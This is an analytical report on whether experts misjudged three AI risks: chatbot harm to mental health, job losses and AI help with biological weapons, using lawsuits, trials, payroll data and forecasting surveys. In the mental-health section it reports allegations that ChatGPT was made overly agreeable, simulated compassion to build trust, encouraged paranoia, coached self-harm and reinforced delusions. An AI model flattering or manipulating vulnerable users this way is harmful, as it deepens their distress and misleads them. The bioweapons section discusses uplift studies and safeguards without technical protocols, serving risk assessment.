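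Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents or friends. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports the states' claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. The states argue that the harmful responses aren't just occasional errors, and they are seeking civil penalties, damages and changes to the product.

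OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users that many competitors lack, though "no system can be perfect". It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day. Those figures are reassuring about the typical teenager but not about those in the lawsuits, because a few teenagers can use a chatbot for hours without raising the average much, and one who uses it for homework can also confide in it at night.

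The courts may not settle whether chatbots cause mental illness or suicide. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so a judge could presumably find that OpenAI misled people about safety without deciding what caused any particular death.

### What 1.2 million people a week can and can't show

In October 2025 the company published its first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Its chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, according to Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. Together the figures give:

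| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs.

Suicidal thoughts are common in the general population, and any group of 800 million people will include many who have them, so the table is not a count of victims. If 1% of users each year went through eight weeks of suicidal planning, for reasons unrelated to AI, and mentioned it to ChatGPT every week, the share showing up in an average week would be 1% × 8/52, or about 0.15%. These inputs are invented, but they show that OpenAI's figure could arise even if ChatGPT had no effect.

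The 0.15% figure doesn't show whether chatbots make things worse or better, because OpenAI would have reported the same figure in either case. If ChatGPT had raised the number of suicidal users by 10%, it would be responsible for about 109,000 of the 1.2 million. If it had lowered the number by 10%, it would have spared about 133,000 other people.

Detection errors also matter when what is being counted is rare. If 0.1% of users were planning suicide, and a detector caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of everyone else, it would flag about 0.14% of users, and more than a third of those would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. The count also misses people in serious danger who never tell a chatbot. And because the people in distress change from week to week, the total over a year must be larger than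 the weekly figure of 1.2 million.

The base rate is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT made 1.2 million people suicidal, but not to the claim that it responded badly to people who were already suicidal. Even if it responded well to 99% of them, it would still fail 12,000 people every week. OpenAI estimated that its latest update cut undesired replies by 65% to 80% across the areas in the table, which means they were roughly three to five times as common before the update.

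### What the studies found

Østergaard was "quite certain" that chatbots can trigger delusions in vulnerable people, but added that his opinion was uninteresting until somebody tested it. The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* reported that psychiatrists at Aarhus then searched the health records of around 54,000 patients. They found 38 for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often delusions that grew worse or more fixed. The true number could be much higher, because the search could only find cases where staff had mentioned a chatbot in their notes. But the records can't show how those 38 patients would have fared without chatbots.

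There is little other research on delusions. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, points out that "AI-associated psychosis" isn't an established diagnosis and that existing reports can't show whether chatbots cause it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the subject, six of them conceptual. The seventh used simulated patients and found that chatbots reinforced delusions to varying degrees, especially when the patient only hinted at them.

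The evidence on loneliness and general well-being is better. Experiments reviewed in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that talking to an AI companion temporarily relieves loneliness. It helped more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In one study, though, texting an AI companion every day helped less than texting a randomly assigned person. In another, students who used a wellness companion app for six weeks had better well-being afterward than students who weren't given the app.

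In a larger trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that people who used it for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. The average participant became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether it caused those changes.

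*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version and either personal or political topics, and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

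People who got the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more interested in AI companionship in future, but their emotional health was no different from that of people who got the cold versions. The margin of error was only 0.05 standard deviations, so this is good evidence against a sizeable average effect of warmth over four weeks. Discussing personal problems left people slightly worse off than discussing politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that the political chats helped a little and the personal ones had no effect, although Kirk and colleagues didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

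Four weeks may be too short. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still deeply engaged had slightly lower well-being, and most of the difference was linked to spending less time with other people. Chatbots may have displaced friends, or people may have become unhappy, seen less of their friends and turned to a chatbot. The study can't show which happened, because it measured the later chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time. Nearly two-thirds of the original group also didn't answer the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

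A few minutes a day with a chatbot seems to have small effects on the average adult, and some people get real comfort from it. None of this work tests what happens when someone in a crisis talks to a chatbot for hours. That situation most needs explaining, but researchers can't ethically create it.

### What tests before release can catch

Companies could have caught part of this problem before release. OpenAI's standard tests already covered suicide and self-harm, but the company added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies only in October 2025, almost three years after launching ChatGPT. On a set of mental health conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 27% of the time, and the updated version did so 92% of the time. The 27% doesn't describe ordinary use, but a failure that large was easy to find once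 somebody looked for it.

Other parts are much harder to catch. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that harm can come from what a long series of warm and individually reasonable replies does to somebody's beliefs and attachments. A tester who checks replies one by one can therefore approve all of them and miss the harm. First impressions also mislead. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A company that trains its models on users' immediate reactions will tend to make the models warmer than people want in the long run.

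Even a large trial cannot reliably detect rare harms. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one user in 10,000, there would be 80,000 crises among 800 million users. A trial with 2,000 people would have about an 18% chance of including even one such case, and the researchers could not tell that the chatbot had caused it.

Some effects may arise only once most people use chatbots. A trial that gives a chatbot to one teenager but not to their friends can't show what happens when all of them are talking to chatbots and have less time for each other. Researchers could learn more after release by linking companies' usage records to health records, with users' consent.

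People who ranked AI risks in 2022 and 2023 should have ranked chatbots' harm to mental health higher, given the evidence they had. They knew that people confide in machines, and from early 2023 they could see how quickly ChatGPT was spreading. It is still unknown whether they also underestimated the amount of harm, because nobody has established how many people chatbots have harmed or helped.

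## Job losses: warnings against employment data

Governments count jobs every month, so warnings of mass unemployment are easier to check than warnings about what chatbots do to people's minds. The latest American count was weak but far from a collapse. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment still fell to 4.0%, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026).

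### Predictions with a deadline

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They were estimating which jobs computers could do, and did not estimate how many employers would find automation worth the cost. Many people nevertheless took the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. L.E.K. Consulting's *Why Call Centers Will Not Disappear as Soon as You Think* gives the horizon as 20 years, which runs to 2033. US unemployment was just over 7% when the estimate was published, and total employment has grown since. Anyone who expected 47% of jobs to disappear has overstated the risk so far. Frey and Osborne's estimate is harder to check, because a job can be automatable for decades before an employer automates it.

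In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both dates have passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists, so he overstated the threat to their jobs. He might have been wrong even if AI could read scans perfectly. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending on how much more of its output people want. If scans become cheaper to read, doctors may order more of them. Hospitals that followed Hinton's advice would now be short of radiologists, who take years to train.

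In May 2025, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The five years end in May 2030, so what he warned of could still happen.

Most Americans also expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew Research Center's 2024 survey, 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and 5% expected more. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues reported that only 39% of the AI experts expected fewer. Neither prediction can be tested until 2044, and "fewer" could mean a loss of 1% or 50%. The experts deserve less deference here than on a technical question, because people can know how AI works without knowing how employers will respond to it.

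### The national figures

November's losses don't look much like the effect of AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and government lost 12,000, while manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. A single month's figures are also weak evidence. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that analysts had expected 90,000 new jobs and that the government cut its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000. Economists found the report hard to reconcile with other indicators, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

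The unemployment rate may understate joblessness because it leaves out people who aren't looking for work. The US labour force shrank by about a million over the past year, from roughly 171 million. But if those million people had stayed and failed to find jobs, unemployment would still be about 4.6%, less than half the lowest figure in Amodei's range.

If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, checked this for the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Its 2026 results showed little relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and changes in total employment. A follow-up that allowed for other differences between occupations found none, according to Stanford Digital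 Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*.

New graduates should be among the first to suffer, since many of them start with routine office work. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked the government's household survey for June to August 2026, because graduate unemployment normally runs nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. The rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump from earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching added nearly two points to the rate, but that wider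 measure showed no significant increase either.

Pay is more worrying. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose 3% over the year to November, while prices rose 3.7%. If AI mainly hurt people through their pay, warnings about job losses alone would be too narrow. But prices can rise faster than wages for many reasons, and these figures can't show whether AI is one of them.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

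The best evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect.

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). In July 2025, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

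Firms created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Young workers' employment did not decline similarly in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with tasks. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed occupations as in others, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

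This is compatible with Yale's results. People aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the workers in the payroll data, and about 57% of them started out in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in those groups therefore removes at most 0.6% of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11). Overall employment at these ages fell by about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss. Some people who would once have become junior programmers presumably took other jobs, which might be why Fairlie and Wu saw no jump in unemployment.

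The table compares employment growth at ages 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap by adjusting for differences between occupations, but they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

| Adjusted for | Gap in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
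| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the −8.0 in the last row is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It is unclear whether the adjustment makes the estimate more accurate. The pandemic may have damaged the skills of recent graduates, in which case the adjustment removes a false signal. But AI may be best at replacing the sort of knowledge people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

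The gap is also much smaller in a national survey. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, a difference within the margin of error. The gap in the payroll data was 13.2 points over a comparable period. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources are similar (21.3 and 23.1 points), so the decline is more believable for office work than for the economy as a whole.

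### What else could have slowed hiring

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the decline began too early for AI to be the main cause. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in AI's reputation, but anyone can check the dates. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies. Job adverts in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates.

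They also show how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter, because everyone turns a year older and no new 22-year-olds join. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. If interest rates slowed hiring most in exposed occupations, the same arithmetic would produce a gap like the one in the payroll data, even if AI had no effect.

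Economists disagree about whether interest rate rises hit AI-exposed occupations hardest, and both sides rely on the same 2020 research by Gregor Zens and colleagues. Iscenko and Millet cite it as evidence that rate rises disproportionately hurt people whose work is easy to automate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its figures for each occupation and found that AI-exposed work was, if anything, less sensitive to rates, because construction reacts strongly to them and has little exposure to AI. But those figures predate 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may not capture how the 2022 rises affected technology and finance.

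Some of the decline is firms undoing their pandemic hiring. Relative to the least exposed fifth, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. By late 2022, the first 13 points of that fall had brought it back to its starting level. If over-hiring were the only cause, the decline should have stopped then. It has continued for more than three years since, including a period when interest rates fell. Interest rates and over-hiring therefore explain the start of the decline better than they explain its continuation.

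Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that exposure to remote work could also account for the fall in junior hiring, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this in the payroll data. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces and matched their answers to official records. AI adoption had no effect on earnings or hours, according to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*. Young Danes' employment also fell in exposed occupations, whether or not their firms encouraged the use of AI. This is fairly strong evidence against AI as the cause in Denmark, unless firms that hadn't adopted AI were also hiring less because they expected to adopt it.

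Slow adoption makes all of these results harder to interpret. Iscenko and Millet report that only 12% of large US businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in the third quarter of 2025, even though surveys suggest that close to half of workers use it. A firm has to secure its data, connect AI to its existing systems and reorganise the work before it can safely replace workers. If every firm that had done this halved its entry-level staff, and these firms employed 12% of entry-level workers, only 6% of entry-level jobs would disappear. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the losses of 2023, but it also makes today's stable employment figures weak evidence about what will happen once most firms have adopted AI.

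### Call centres and offices

Call centres are a useful test because chatbots already answer customers. Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in line with other office work until ChatGPT's release. Since then it has stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation. Half of the workers who leave move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

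A fall of 5.3% in nearly three years is still far from a collapse. Fortune reports that offshore call centres are still growing. It quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who suggests that AI makes it easier for countries with different languages to trade labour. Some jobs lost in rich countries may therefore reappear elsewhere.

Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, or about 4.5% fewer, than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The estimate comes from researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US, who say firms never hired the missing workers. They also warn that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

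Layoffs are a poor measure of an effect that works through hiring, because employers don't announce the people they decide not to hire. *Companies that eliminated positions because of AI now looking to rehire employees* (WPXI, 2026) reported that employers had blamed AI for nearly 90,000 US job cuts in 2026 by late June. The figure for all of 2025 was nearly 55,000, according to the Miami Herald. American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, so if employers are telling the truth, AI accounts for at most about 1% of the total. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI has been a convenient excuse for the cuts. Some of the firms that blamed AI are already looking to rehire.

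### The time left for Amodei's warning

The early end of Amodei's time range has passed without the losses he described. In July 2026 his company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he had expected more job displacement by now.

For unemployment to rise from 4% to 10%, the number of unemployed people would have to increase by about 10 million, or some 240,000 a month until May 2030. This is possible, since the rate rose from 5% to 10% in less than two years from the start of 2008, but there is no sign of it in the current figures.

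Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs is closer to what has happened. The shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations grew by 4 points in 11 months. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, so even if AI caused all of it, losses would have to speed up to reach the half he warned of. They might, because AI is improving quickly and most large firms had barely begun to use it in 2025. It is too early to say whether he overstated the risk to these jobs, and because he said only that AI "could" eliminate them, smaller losses by 2030 would not prove him wrong.

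Some of the reassurance has been less careful than the warnings. Fairlie and Wu report that Jensen Huang called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". The overall employment figures are consistent with his view so far. But employers have cut back on hiring young people for the kind of work that AI automates, and call centres have shrunk for two years. That is too much evidence to dismiss as nonsense, even if interest rates and remote work turn out to explain a good part of it.

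## Biological weapons: forecasts, laboratory trials and no attack so far

No one is reported to have used AI to start an epidemic. This risk has no outcome data comparable to the monthly employment figures, so the evidence on whether experts understate it is indirect. It comes from forecasts, experiments on how much AI helps novices, and what AI companies do and see.

The largest study of expert opinion is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025). Its participants, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters, estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%. Participants then gave new estimates for various abilities AI might have by early 2026. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a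 written test about troubleshooting experiments. The forecasters' answers were similar.

Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. This error was larger than most errors in forecasts of mathematics and coding scores, and it concerned an ability that the experts had linked to a fivefold increase in risk.

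A second survey casts doubt on the conclusion Perrigo (2025) drew in TIME magazine's *In the Loop*, that human-caused pandemics could now be five times more likely than a year earlier. That conclusion assumes the experts would have stood by their hypothetical answer once the hypothesis came true. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test, and their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%.

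The comparison is loose, because these were different people and their question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, if they had given the test result as much weight as the first panel said it deserved, their median would have been much nearer 1.5%. Perhaps they hadn't absorbed the news that AI had passed the test, or perhaps the test seemed less important once that had happened and the world looked much the same. Their answers also varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%. And the question counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so part of the 0.3% is the risk of accidents.

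### From written answers to laboratory work

AI clearly helps novices with written biology questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17% across several tests. On the virology test that o3 had passed, they scored 28% with AI and 5% with the internet alone. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, and the number of correct answers rose by a factor of about 3.5.

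Someone who can answer a question about an experiment can't necessarily do the experiment. A test question describes the problem in an expert's terms. At a laboratory bench, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and then do the work by hand. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. Anthropic has suggested that advanced AI could supply some of it, because an AI model, unlike a website, can help while the work is going on.

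Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours each weekday over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without their usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. They measured how many participants completed three core tasks, which modelled the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Earlier published studies of hands-on work had at most ten participants each.

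Four people with AI completed all three tasks, as did five people without it. Parry and colleagues had collected predictions before anyone knew the result:

| Median prediction of | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated how often novices would succeed, with or without AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The sample included just 17 virologists, so their larger error may mean little, but people who do such work every day could easily forget how hard it is for beginners.

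So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But the trial still limits how large the effect could have been. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends to about 7 percentage points in AI's favour, less than half the 15 points that the typical respondent expected.

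AI looks more useful in the partial results. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling the results from all the tasks suggests that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis because so few people had finished, and it therefore deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching somebody do the work helped more than reading instructions.

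### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the result by reading the participants' notebooks and their conversations with AI. They found an explanation besides the obvious one, which is that novices lacked the manual skill to use what AI told them. The research organisation RAND ran the reanalysis jointly with SecureBio, a biosecurity group that had helped run the virology test on o3.

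In one of the core tasks, participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the lab work. Only 29 people in the AI group had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original analysis put the success rate at 21% because it counted all 56 people who had requested the right materials, although many of them had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. The lower rate made practical skill seem to be the main obstacle, but the AI models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes.

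If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan and had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and it covers only one of the three tasks. Still, the estimate is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to the models people use now. One of the trial's authors reports in a METR (2026) post that four new leading models came out while the trial was running.

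These studies are not fully independent. Luca Righetti worked on both the 2025 forecasting study and the laboratory trial, and Jon Sanders worked on the forecasting study and the reanalysis. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design. The trial's main finding was reassuring, which is evidence that the researchers were not looking only for alarming results.

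### What developers did and saw

AI companies used to be able to rule out this danger quickly with written biology tests, because a model that did worse than experts presumably couldn't help an attacker much. METR points out that models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the tests can no longer rule it out. A laboratory trial could, but it takes months, and companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

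Companies have added safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. Perrigo reports that by July 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that AI tools were becoming able to give attackers meaningful help. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests clearly showed that its 2025 models couldn't give a sophisticated user much help with dangerous research, so the company aimed its safeguards mostly at novices. Anthropic says it "cannot make that same assurance" about today's models, and it now restricts many biology questions that also have legitimate uses.

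The restrictions are better evidence of what Anthropic believes than a public warning, because they make the product less useful to scientists who pay for it. But they show only that the company thinks the risk is too large to ignore. A company that put its chance of contributing to an epidemic at 1 in 1,000 might well adopt the same safeguards as one that put it at 1 in 10, and either might do so partly to protect its reputation.

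Some developers ask the narrower question of whether a new model gives more help than those already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial comparing how much its new model and Kimi K3, another company's model, helped novices with planning. The participants did no laboratory work, and Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. Such comparisons are a sensible way to judge what one release adds, but if every new model is slightly more helpful than the last, each can pass while the help available to an attacker keeps growing.

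In September 2026, Anthropic also published five cases of people using its models for research that could support biological weapons. It believes no other company has published such evidence about its own platform. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in one case the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how a virus could become more harmful, though the same research might lead to better vaccines. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* adds that the company withheld the researchers' names partly because it was uncertain about their aims. In another case, however, Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour.

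The cases show trained people, some with links to military institutes, going to some trouble to get access to AI for sensitive research. They aren't evidence that terrorists are using AI to build weapons, because these people were working scientists and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. The cases also don't show how common such requests are, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and didn't say how many people use its models for biology. Scientists' good intentions are only partly reassuring, since Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme believed their work was basic or defensive.

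### Too little worry or too much?

People who think experts understated the risk can point out that AI passed the virology test more than five years before most experts expected, and that the laboratory trial tested old models on the people least able to use them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let more people use specialised design software and let experts test far more designs. METR says trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run than the one with novices, and wants researchers to start piloting them now.

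The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, also warned in October 2026 that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). He may have seen secret evidence that outsiders can't check.

Those who think the risk is overstated can reply that the trial was much easier than a real attack would be. Participants had a working laboratory, all the materials and no reason to hide, and they never had to combine the separate stages. Even so, about 19 in 20 failed to complete the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials without attracting attention, and would have to want to kill a great many people, which very few trained biologists do.

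The argument about skill is weaker than the arguments about materials and intent. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) say that critics lump together basic techniques, which people can learn in weeks, and expert judgement, which takes years. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected novices to find hard. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, so skills that people can learn individually can still add up to a serious obstacle.

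Jia and colleagues also note that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. They cite this to show how common laboratory skills are, but it also supports the other side. If more than a million Americans have earned such degrees in the past decade and none has deliberately started an epidemic, a lack of basic skills can't be the only thing preventing one. Either very few people must want to start one, or the remaining steps must be very hard.

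Even if only one person in several million wants to cause an epidemic, AI would roughly double the risk if it doubled the share of people who could. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the effect for lone attackers, using a model based on past cases and expert opinion. In its model, if AI enabled another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 / 0.0085). GovAI cautions that state programmes and other kinds of attack would need separate analysis.

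The laboratory trial suggests that mid-2025 models fell short of that 10-point increase, at least for novices with eight weeks to practise, because the upper end of its margin of error was about 7 points. No published trial shows whether the same is true of current models.

The two sides should agree more easily on precautions. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4%, close to where it had started, if AI models were also better protected against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to vet customers and orders. Someone who thinks 1.25% is far too high could still support these measures, because the measures would also make an attack without AI harder.

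### What a quiet period is worth

Unlike extinction, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would leave survivors to record it, so the lack of one is evidence about the risk. But the evidence is weak, because such an epidemic would be unlikely in any given year even if the more worried experts were right. AI matched the virologists less than two years ago, and even over two full years, the chance of no such epidemic would be 99.4% if the yearly risk were 0.3% (0.997²) and 97.0% if it were 1.5% (0.985²).

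Someone who began by thinking those two figures equally likely would have an average estimate of 0.9% a year. Two quiet years should lower that average only to 0.89%, and it would take about 57 quiet years for them to think the lower figure twice as likely as the higher one. Two quiet years are stronger evidence against much higher estimates, because a risk of 50% a year would leave only a 25% chance of such a period.

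Counting failed attempts would be more informative than waiting for a successful one. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in 50 causes an epidemic. A yearly risk of 1.5% then means 0.75 attempts a year, and a risk of 0.3% means 0.15. The chance of seeing no attempts in two years would be about 22% at the higher risk and 74% at the lower, so two years without an attempt would favour the lower figure by more than three to one. But nobody outside the security services can be confident of knowing about every attempt. Anthropic's cases also show how hard it can be to distinguish an attempt from ordinary research, even for a company that can read the requests.

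Experiments can change estimates much faster. When Parry and colleagues told 65 of their respondents the result of the laboratory trial, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents' median estimate was 0.7% for a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it.

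They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. That would be slow improvement, given that models have already stopped making some of the mistakes that held novices back in 2025. Experts in this field have underestimated AI before, but they have also overestimated how much it helps with laboratory work. Until somebody repeats the trial with current models, it is too early to say whether they are underestimating the risk.

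## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the fear of losing control

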